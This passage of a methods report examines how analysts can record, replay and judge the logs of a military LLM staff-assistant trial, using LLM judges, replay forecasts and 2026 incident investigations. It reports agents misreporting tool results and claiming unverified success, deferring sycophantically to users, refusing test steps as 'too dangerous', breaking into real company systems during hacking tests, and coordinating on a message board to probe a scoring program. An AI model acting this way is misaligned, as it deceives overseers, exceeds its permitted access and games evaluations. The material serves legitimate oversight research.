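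According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, three of the ten officials who answered did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. The department's principles for responsible AI encourage such monitoring, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with those principles. The director of the review pointed out that the principles come from a memo, which doesn't have the force of a department instruction.

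The survey can't show how common the problem is, because the department has more than 300 AI projects and the GAO selected the ten it asked about. Some were at an early stage, so their officials may not have had a monitoring plan yet. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance, which may have little in common with a staff assistant.

Someone may still monitor a project when the answer is "don't know", and monitoring doesn't necessarily involve keeping a log. A team might check every hour that a system is running without storing the results. But recording is easier to add during design, so it is a bad sign if the people responsible for a project don't know whether anyone plans to monitor it.

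The office that could help them is understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

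The department agreed to address the division's staffing needs, but officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. Official policy also favours speed. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### The gap between the record needed and the record described

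The table compares the main items analysts need with the manual on operational tests and the published accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3. The manual covers some kinds of AI but not language models, so none of its requirements is mandatory for a language model test.

| Item needed | Does Manual 5000.101 require it? | Do the DASH accounts report it? | Finding lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input the model received | Not explicitly | No | Whether the model had received the user's opinion or an error message before it answered |
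| Tool calls, results and errors | Not explicitly | No | Whether "I checked" was true |
| Every output, including discarded ones | Not explicitly | Only counts, speeds and quality scores | Whether the model disagreed before it gave in |
| Reasoning trace | No, though testers must assess how well people can interpret the system's decisions | No | Whether the model had processed an error that it left out of its answer |
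| Model and data versions | Yes | No | Whether behaviour changed because of an update |
| What the operator did with each output | Not explicitly, though testers must evaluate human-machine teaming | Only that researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork | Whether a false statement ended up in an order |
| True state of the scenario over time | Not explicitly, though accuracy scores need correct answers | No, only ratings of whether plans were viable | Whether the user's opinion was wrong when the model endorsed it |
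| Unexpected behaviour | Yes | Subtle errors in DASH 2, no hallucinations observed in DASH 3 | Early signs of a pattern worth searching for |

Testers may have kept an item marked "no" in the second column. Units can record more than a manual requires, and they often don't publish their test plans. A press article can also leave out most of the data collected in an experiment.

DASH 2 probably produced a much better record than the public accounts describe. Henley reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. To work that out, somebody must have traced many of the bad recommendations to a common cause, which would be difficult without detailed data. The research unit that studied the operators may also have recorded their individual decisions.

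Another CDAO project shows how little of a test can become public. The office and its partners tested language models for military medicine and found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that a spokesperson mentioned demographic biases but would share little else about the findings. According to *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the department's head of responsible AI, his division also leads efforts to find weaknesses in the most advanced models by attacking them. Some of that work may well examine sycophancy or misreporting.

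Analysts with access to an unpublished record can still use it, but a staff planning its own trial can't copy the method, and outside researchers can't check the results.

### The testers' case for collecting less

Testers have good reasons to keep their records narrow. Their job is to judge whether a system is effective and suitable, usually in time for a decision about buying or fielding it. They are not expected to answer a question that somebody might ask about colonels and captains a year later. The department also wants faster testing, and extra recording could slow a test down. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes plans to modernise weapons tests so that new equipment reaches the forces sooner.

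The burden on units can be heavy. Interviewing each of 200 operators for ten minutes a day would take more than 330 hours of their training time over a ten-day exercise. Putting an observer at every desk would be an even greater burden and might change how people worked.

Recording also costs money, and the guidebook's warning about too much data applies to language models as well. A test team with no one to read the logs may prefer a few measures it can analyse properly. Companies may also object to sharing their system prompts or scaffold details if they keep the intellectual property rights in their tools, as they did in DASH 2. The Department of Defense manual advises testers to use contracts to obtain access to models, training data and the developer's computing environment. A staff could also use contracts to obtain full inputs, but it would have to negotiate them before the trial.

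The objections about time are strongest against interviews and observers, and a staff can answer them by using small random samples. They are weaker against storing the full text of each exchange, because the scaffold already has to assemble the input before sending it to the model, and saving a copy takes no effort from the operators. If the test team has no time to read the copies, it can leave them for later analysts, who could not recreate the text if it had not been saved.

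Testers could also evaluate misreporting under their existing mandate. Under the manual, they are to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, and they could reasonably apply the same standard to a staff assistant. If a captain accepts the assistant's statement "I checked all three databases", testers need to know that the third query timed out before they can judge his reaction.

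## Can a recorded exchange be run again to test an explanation?

If a trial kept the full input for an exchange, analysts can run that input through the model again, either unchanged or with one element altered. Replays can provide comparisons missing from the log, such as what the assistant would have written to the major if he hadn't said he trusted the northern bridge.

### The steps of a replay

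Suppose the northern bridge could not in fact carry tanks, and an analyst suspects that the assistant recommended the northern route because the major had written that he thought it could. The analyst would test this as follows:

1. Restore the model version and settings that the log gives for that exchange.
2. Load the assembled input from the log, word for word.
3. Run it 50 times, because a single answer could be a fluke.
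4. Delete the sentence containing the major's opinion, leave everything else alone, and run the new version 50 times.
5. Have somebody label all 100 answers by a written rule, without knowing which version produced which answer.
6. Compare the two counts.

The sentence has to be removed everywhere it appears. The major may have given the same opinion an hour earlier, or the assistant may have repeated it in a reply that is still in the conversation history.

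### What the counts show

The assistant endorses the northern route in 41 of 50 runs (82%) with the opinion left in and in 12 of 50 (24%) with it removed. The difference is 58 percentage points (95% interval roughly 42 to 74), so chance is a poor explanation. The two inputs differ only in the sentence stating the opinion, so that sentence raised the rate.

Like the estimate from the log, the replay can't show whether the opinion caused the particular answer the major received. It also doesn't show why the sentence had this effect. The assistant may have deferred to the major, or it may have treated his remark as evidence about the bridge, as Shapira and colleagues' results suggest models often do. The analyst can test for deference by moving the claim into an unsigned situation report. If the assistant still endorses the route about 41 times, deference to the user is probably not the reason.

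The main limitation is that the result concerns only one message about one bridge. Running each version 500 times would narrow the interval to about five points either side, but would not show how the assistant responds to other officers or other questions. The analyst also chose this exchange because it looked suspicious, so the effect is probably larger than in a typical exchange.

To estimate the disposition, analysts should replay many exchanges a few times each. They could run each of the 300 exchanges in which an operator stated a wrong view five times with the view and five times without it. At 20,000 tokens a run, these 3,000 runs would take 60 million tokens of input, less than 4% of the model's input during the trial. Officers tend to offer opinions on hard questions, but this wouldn't bias the estimate because each exchange is compared with itself. The estimate would still apply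 only to the kinds of question that came up in the exercise.

Replay can also test explanations of misreporting. The assistant told the captain it had checked all three databases, perhaps because the time-out message was buried in a long input and had little influence on its answer. Analysts could move the message to the end of the input and count how often the assistant then discloses the failure. If the count hardly changes, they should look for another explanation.

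### Why the same input gives different answers

Fixing the seed makes the random choice of tokens repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it doesn't prevent differences in the arithmetic. Even at a temperature of zero, when the model always takes the most probable token, the same input often doesn't give the same answer every time.

Running the same prompt again can produce a different answer, even at temperature zero. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave an openly available Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

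The cause is rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets zero, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which on a typical server depends on how many requests it is processing together. Other people's use of the server can slightly change the probabilities the model calculates.

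A tiny change usually has no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

One study tested four fairly small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For a model that writes long reasoning traces, the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations was about nine percentage points on one set of competition mathematics problems and about one point on a larger set. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

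Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation between repeated runs partly to the unpredictable order in which parts of a processor finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, arguing that the changing load on the server is the main cause. In either case, analysts should alternate between the two versions of an input. If they ran all the versions with the major's opinion on a busy afternoon and all the others at night, the two sets would differ in server load as well as in that sentence. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that small numerical differences can also affect answers at temperatures above zero.

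Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant code so that the additions always happen in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test, the fastest version of the rewritten code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this and later work that exact repetition is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

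A staff that controls its own servers could use this method during the trial. If an unchanged replay at temperature zero reproduced the logged answer word for word, the input record would almost certainly be complete. But exact repetition can't replace sampling, because 50 runs would produce the same answer 50 times. If deleting the major's sentence changed the answer, the analyst couldn't tell whether the sentence had a strong effect or only broke a near-tie between two tokens. When enough computing power is available, Yuan and colleagues recommend many runs at a temperature above zero, reported with error bars.

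### How well replays match real behaviour

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI uses large-scale replay to forecast how it will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The researchers kept each conversation up to a randomly chosen user message, discarded the old model's reply and had the new model write one. A language model then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers labelled the new model's real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the two sets.

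Two of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 concern misreporting. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast from the replay was 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. For misrepresenting whether work was complete, the forecast was 281 and the real figure was 259.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The researchers also compared replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content such as hate speech. In the 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

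For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall on the researchers' main statistical test than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed substantially between the two models. The researchers finalised these forecasts before looking at the outcomes but after GPT-5.4's release, because they had improved the replay software in the meantime.

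The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the replay environment rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect that the replay software differed from the software that served real users.

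Analysts of a field trial should run the same check before they alter anything. If they replay the 2,000 exchanges with failed tool calls, unchanged, and find 20 false reports instead of the 80 in the log, something in the input or the settings must be different. The provider may have added instructions that nobody recorded, or the replay software may have changed the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework inserted hidden tags into old messages when it reloaded them. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, but they affected the models' answers about who had written the messages. Analysts should therefore compare the raw request with the logged input.

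OpenAI's results may not fully apply in a headquarters. The ChatGPT study left out conversations with file attachments, but much of a staff assistant's input is documents. The researchers also regenerated only one reply per conversation. Replaying a longer exchange would require the user's responses to the new replies. If the assistant had warned the major about the bridge, he would have typed something different next, and no log contains that message.

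Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were real or tests. It classed 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all of the conventional tests as tests. This is encouraging for trials because it suggests that, although an exchange from an exercise may already contain the word "EXERCISE", replaying it need not add further signs of a test.

### When the model asks for something the log doesn't contain

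Analysts can often avoid running any tools by replaying only the last step of an exchange. In the captain's case, the input for that step contains the two sets of stock figures and the time-out message, so the model only has to write the answer. But to test whether an officer's opinion affected what the assistant looked up, they have to start earlier and let the model make its own tool calls.

When the model repeats a logged call, the replay software should return the logged result. Sending the query to the live transport database could ruin the test, because the database probably wouldn't time out again and the model would have no failure to disclose. Live tools can also be dangerous, since the model might send a real movement request.

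When an exchange is run again, the model may make a tool call that isn't in the recording. For example, if a major's opinion is removed from its input, the model might query the engineer database for a bridge's weight limit. Analysts can run this query on a saved copy of the database, have another language model write a plausible result, or stop the run and count it separately.

Analysts shouldn't just discard runs that leave the logged path, because these may be the most careful ones. Suppose 20 of the 50 runs without the major's opinion leave it by querying the engineer database, and all 20 would have rejected the northern route. Discarding them raises the endorsement rate from 24% (12 of 50) to 40% (12 of 30). If no runs with the opinion leave the logged path, the opinion's apparent effect falls from 58 percentage points to 42.

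Williams and colleagues tested simulated tools on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents. One language model wrote the tool results, and another tried to tell which session in each pair was real and which was simulated. At first, the simulated session passed as the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the project's files as they stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judging model couldn't tell them apart. The original session also helped reproduce temporary failures such as lost connections.

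A simulated result can be realistic but wrong. If the simulator returns a made-up 70-tonne limit for the northern bridge, the assistant's recommendation becomes reasonable and the run no longer tests the analyst's explanation. A saved copy of the database is safer for questions of fact, and exercise control can check the figures it returns.

### When the model is no longer available

Replaying the same exchange requires the same model, which may become unavailable soon after the trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an update on 6 August that put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while two other OpenAI products kept the July version. Both versions had the same name, so an analyst who asked for "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month could have received the wrong one. The same update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT.

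A customer can also drop a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. In September 2026, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that the Maven work had moved months earlier.

Anthropic still sells Claude to the public, but analysts couldn't send a classified log to a public service. Even if the log were unclassified, the public version might differ from the one on the military network. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, so future trials may use models from several suppliers, which would mean more versions to preserve.

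If the model's files are openly available, the staff can store a copy with the log. For a commercial model, they could negotiate a contract that keeps the exact version running for, say, a year after the trial. If neither is possible, they should run the most obvious replays before the exercise ends, such as rerunning a random sample of exchanges with the operators' stated opinions removed. Those results would still be available after the model is withdrawn, but analysts couldn't use them to test explanations they thought of later.

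### When another model continues the exchange

Analysts can still run the log through a different model. This can show whether the model that replaced Claude would also endorse the northern bridge, but not why Claude endorsed it. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

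Old logs can still be useful for this purpose. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024, through much newer models. Forecasts from the WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations.

However, the new model receives a conversation containing replies it never wrote. Wang and colleagues studied whether models notice this by asking them to make simple choices, such as between independent and blockbuster video games. They first found questions that a model always answered the same way. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option, presented it as the model's own, and recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice. Separately, they asked the model whether it had written the text.

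Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the opposing replies inserted into its history, depending on their position, and never disowned its own text in this test. More often, an inserted reply from earlier in the conversation affected its behaviour without the model identifying it. In 28% of those trials, the model returned to its usual preference while claiming the inserted reply as its own. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, 14 models almost never mentioned inserted replies when simply told to continue. Analysts therefore can't assume a replay is sound just because the model didn't object to its history.

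Asking the model whether a transcript is its own isn't reliable either. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at recognising work that wasn't its own in long coding sessions but close to chance in chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 classified almost every coding session it saw as not its own, including most of the successful sessions it had produced.

Replaying an exchange with a different model could distort a test for sycophancy. Suppose Claude told a major at 0900 that a bridge had a 60-tonne limit, and he objected at 0910 that the limit was lower. If a different model continues from there and repeats the 60-tonne figure, it may be standing by the evidence. But if it gives a new figure, it may be giving in to the major, or it may be giving the figure it would have given at 0900.

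Analysts can avoid the problem by replaying only the first message of each conversation, which comes before any reply from the assistant. If each of the 200 operators starts one new conversation a day, that leaves 2,000 of the 80,000 exchanges to replay. For later messages, analysts can keep Claude's replies the same in both versions and change only the major's objection. The difference between the versions should then be less distorted than either rate alone, though the new model might still respond differently to an objection to one of its own answers.

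## How are large logs analysed, and what have such analyses established?

Analysts have to find a suspicious exchange before they can replay it. Reading the invented trial's 80,000 exchanges at three minutes each would take one person 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Analysts therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that labels behaviour according to a written rubric, to read most of the log. People decide what the judge should look for, and they check its labels.

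The most detailed guide to this work comes from Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR. It has seven steps, from defining the purpose of an analysis to using the results. Kirgis and colleagues give four principles that largely overlap with it. The trial's analysts could apply both to the worry that the assistant leaves out warnings in its input, such as a bridge's weight limit.

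### From a worry to a tested judge

Analysts first decide what they need the answer for, which Kirgis and colleagues argue determines the burden of proof. If the staff wants to know whether the assistant ever endangered someone's life by leaving out a warning, a few confirmed cases are enough, and the main risk is missing one. If the staff wants to know whether colonels get fewer warnings than captains, false alarms matter as much as misses.

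They then check that the log contains the necessary evidence, which for a field trial is the full text of every document the model received. Tidying the log can destroy evidence. In their example, a test of hacking skills, Dubois and colleagues filtered out incomplete runs. Doing the same with logs from a headquarters could bias the misreporting rate in the same way as losing records to a network fault.

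Next, people read a sample of exchanges. Dubois and colleagues suggest including long and short ones, ones with tool errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the hacking test, reading showed that scores were unexpectedly low because agents were declining key steps as "too dangerous". The researchers searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search missed refusals phrased differently. Searching a headquarters' logs for "warning" would fail for the same reason, since an engineer may write only "max 30 t".

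The reading helps the analysts turn their worry into a rubric, a set of conditions that a judge can apply. For this trial, an exchange might count as an omission if all of these are true:

- A document in the model's final input contained a limit, danger or doubt.
- It was relevant to what the operator asked.
- The answer did not mention it in any words.
- The operator had not already shown that he knew about it.

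The first draft of a category's definition will leave out some real cases. Dubois and colleagues had a category for agents that avoided a task without openly refusing, then found agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They rewrote the definition to include them.

For sycophancy, the guide suggests looking for insincere praise and excessive agreement, such as "You're absolutely right". These phrases are easy to find, but an assistant may use them when the officer is right, or endorse his mistake without them. A judge would do better to record only whether the answer endorses a given claim, which is all the subtraction used earlier requires.

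Dubois and colleagues found that a judge sometimes continues the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so the prompt should mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends. They recommend having the judge explain its reasoning before giving a label and cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report content that isn't there. Judges can also overlook material in the middle of a long text. The usual remedy is to split the text, but a judge checking whether an answer omitted a warning needs both the document and the answer.

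Finally, people label a separate set of exchanges without seeing the judge's labels, and the analysts compare the two sets of labels. In the hacking test, the judge sorted responses into four categories of refusal and agreed with the researcher in 99.0% of cases. Refusals are about the easiest thing to judge because they are fairly objective. Whether a warning was "relevant" is more debatable, so several officers should label each exchange and discuss their disagreements. If the analysts switch to a different judge model, they have to repeat the comparison.

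### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the assistant omitted a warning in 400 of the 80,000 exchanges, or 0.5%. The judge catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning omitted | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| No omission | 1,592 | 78,008 | 79,600 |
| All exchanges | 1,952 | 78,048 | 80,000 |

Only 360 of the 1,952 flags are correct, or about 18%. Exchanges without an omission outnumber those with one by 199 to 1, so even the judge's small error rate produces many false flags. If the staff reported the share of flagged exchanges as the rate of omissions, their figure would be 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate.

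The usual validation test can hide this problem. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a balanced selection from each class, which is a sensible way to find out what causes a judge's errors. But on 200 exchanges with an omission and 200 without, this judge would flag 180 of the first group and four of the second, so about 98% of its flags would be right. Its precision on the full log would be much lower.

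In theory, analysts can correct the rate with a formula:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the formula gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5%, which is correct. But the analysts have to estimate the false-flag rate from a sample. Suppose they test the judge on 500 exchanges that people have found to contain no omission. If it wrongly flags ten, the formula gives 400 omissions in the whole trial. If it flags eight, the formula gives about 760, and if it flags twelve, about 37. The formula is therefore nearly useless for rare behaviour without a very large validation set.

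### What people add

Having people review the flags is a better solution. Reading all 1,952 at three minutes each would take just under 100 hours and give the analysts 360 confirmed cases that they could quote, count and replay.

The analysts would still not know about the 40 omissions the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, they have to sample unflagged exchanges, as Dubois and colleagues also advise. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 78,048, chosen at random. Each omission they found would add about 78 to the estimated total, but most samples of this size would contain none. Finding none would put the upper limit at 0.3%, or about 234 missed cases, by the rule of three used for the Air Force's hallucination checks. The analysts could then report that the trial contained at least 360 omissions and probably fewer than about 600.

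That range is wide given the additional 50 hours of reading. Analysts can narrow it by sampling more of the exchanges where misses are likely, such as those the judge marked as uncertain, and adjusting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

An ordinary program can sometimes select the exchanges the judge should read. For false reports about failed tool calls, it can pick out the 2,000 exchanges in which a call failed. These contain 80 false reports, or 4%. The same judge would catch 72 of them and wrongly flag about 38 of the other 1,920 exchanges, so about 65% of its flags would be right. It would also read only a fortieth of all the exchanges.

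Comparisons between groups need a separate check. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges can prefer longer answers. If the assistant writes longer answers to colonels, the judge may miss more of what those answers leave out, and the assistant will appear more candid with colonels than it is. People should check enough exchanges from each rank to find out whether the judge makes the same mistakes across ranks.

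Once the labels are reliable, Kirgis and colleagues advise counting how often the behaviour occurs with each outcome before attempting any more elaborate analysis. In the trial, the outcome might be whether the officer used the answer in an order. If officers discarded nearly every answer that contained an omission, the omissions did little harm in the exercise, though they would still be evidence of a disposition.

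### What analysts found in benchmark logs

Kirgis and colleagues applied their own principles to τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test in which 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Excluding those tasks nearly doubled the mean score. They got their first leads from tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Exercise control could look for the same patterns in its marks, since a question that every capable officer and assistant gets "wrong" may have a wrong answer key.

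The researchers gave two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instructions, logs and answer keys for failed runs. Under the rubric, the judges could blame the task only if the agent had followed the written policy, had reasonably done what the customer asked, and had failed because of something wrong with the task. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that matched the researchers' | Faulty tasks missed |
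|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 (73%) | 1 |
| Human team at Amazon | 24 | 20 (83%) | 5 |

The judges missed very few faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks (48%). About two thirds of its flags were correct, but the share was that high only because half the tasks were faulty. Omitted warnings in the trial would be much rarer, so if a judge with the same error rates looked for them, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. These judges were useful because people had only 50 tasks to check.

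The comparison of how often GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in to persistent passengers used a stricter rubric. A case counted only if a clear policy forbade the request, the passenger pressed for it, and the agent then granted it. Breaking the policy without being pressed was a different mistake. Analysts would want the same order of events for sycophancy. However, the published error rates are for the judges that looked for faulty tasks, so the accuracy of the persuasion labels is less clear.

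Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, worked on a scale closer to that of a large field trial. They ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, compared with at least 1.6 billion in the invented trial. They used GPT-5 to judge 2,184 of the transcripts, from four of the benchmarks.

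It found some misreporting. One agent had to find a bar with wheelchair access and, without checking any source, stated that the nearest bar had it. Another had to reproduce a scientific result, but put "reasonable" constants into the program and claimed success. In eight cases, agents found the answers to a test online. Others took actions that would have been expensive in real life, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

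The analysis also found that a scaffold from the airline benchmark's official code gave the agent worked examples that included questions from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs they had to discard. The same could happen in a headquarters if somebody accidentally put exercise control's answer key where the assistant's search tool could find it. The assistant would appear to perform very well, and analysts could find out why only by checking its logged inputs.

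Their figures also show why analysts should check how often a label appears in both failed and successful runs. On a test of scientific programming, the judge found a tool error in 98% of failed runs and in every successful one, so the presence of an error did not distinguish failure from success. On another test, in which agents searched the web, obstacles such as a crashing browser appeared in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones, so they are a much more plausible cause of failure.

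Even then, Kapoor and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. Removing an obstacle might let the agent succeed, or might only let it reach its next mistake. To find out, they would have had to restore each run to the point of failure, correct the error and continue from there. That was beyond their computing budget, but a trial with good records could do it for a few dozen exchanges.

People checked 116 of the judge's flags, across three benchmarks, and agreed with between 87% and 100% of them. At least some of the behaviours were common. On two benchmarks, the judge flagged instruction violations in more than 60% of the failed runs. A judge with the same error rates could have much lower precision on a rare behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues did not estimate how many cases the judge missed, because searching such long transcripts for them was too difficult.

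### What logs established about real incidents

Two investigations in 2026 had to work out from logs what AI agents had done and why. In both cases, the agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking skills. That is very different from military staff work, but analysts of a field trial would also face incomplete records and too much text.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found three incidents, in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by Willison (2026). A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of runs would have produced about 2,800 false flags alongside those six.

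The full inputs were essential to explaining the breaches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. The transcripts suggested that Claude mostly had not knowingly attacked real companies, although someone who saw only the break-ins could have concluded that it had. In two of the four runs that affected one company, Claude had wrongly concluded that the company was a deliberate part of the test.

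The transcripts also showed differences between the models that a count of breaches would have missed. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after concluding that its target was probably real. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real system, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*.

Anthropic concluded that it had no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This is a company's assessment of its own models, and it depends on how well their reasoning traces show what influenced them. But the prompts and the configuration error also support the conclusion that most of the models misjudged their situation, and that evidence doesn't depend on the traces.

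The July disclosure wrongly dated the earliest incident to April. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had relied on an AI agent's search of the transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, and that the search had missed some runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Even an accurate judge misses incidents in transcripts it isn't given. The September assessment covered about 481 million transcripts, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), and the same outside partner had built all four of the tests in question.

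OpenAI invited outsiders to study the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

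*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an article in The Decoder, gives OpenAI's July account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret string as proof that it had broken into a target. The logs showed that agents had worked out how to generate these strings within hours of setting up the board, so they had little need to steal them. But their messages and traces described a scoring program that would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

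This is fairly strong evidence about motive, in the limited sense of what the agents' actions were meant to achieve, because what the agents wrote fits what they did. But as far as the investigators could learn, the scoring program did not check transcripts at all. A reader of the logs who didn't know this might have taken the agents' description of the program as accurate.

The investigators list many limits to their analysis. Their first visit lasted two days, and they returned twice, once to ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together and once for a more complete set of transcripts. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name. Their data never included a small part of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts were false in places because of the faked tool calls mentioned earlier.

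OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the reasoning traces. The investigators state that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A contractor whose assistant is on trial might ask for similar control over what analysts publish, so the staff should settle the terms before the exercise.

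The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during the models' training, which limited what it could establish about how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Investigators can use logs to find out what a model did and what information it was given, but not which part of its training made the behaviour likely.

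### Do judges share the faults of the models they read?

The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lying in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it".

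This is an extreme case of a general objection. If language models flatter, skim and overstate their work, a judge built on one may do so too, and a second judge used to check it may have the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed piece of text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. Their results give this some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the researchers on 40 of the 50 airline tasks, nearly as often as the human team at Amazon, which agreed with the researchers on 41.

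That reply deals with the judge's ability, but the objection is partly about its dispositions. A judge may be able to recognise an endorsement of a false claim and still excuse it. If models treat a user's assertion as evidence, as Shapira and colleagues suspect, a judge that reads the major's confident statement that the northern bridge will take tanks may mark the assistant's endorsement of it as correct. The analysts can prevent this by hiding the major's message from the judge and asking it only whether the answer states that the bridge can carry tanks. They can then check that claim against exercise control's record without using a model.

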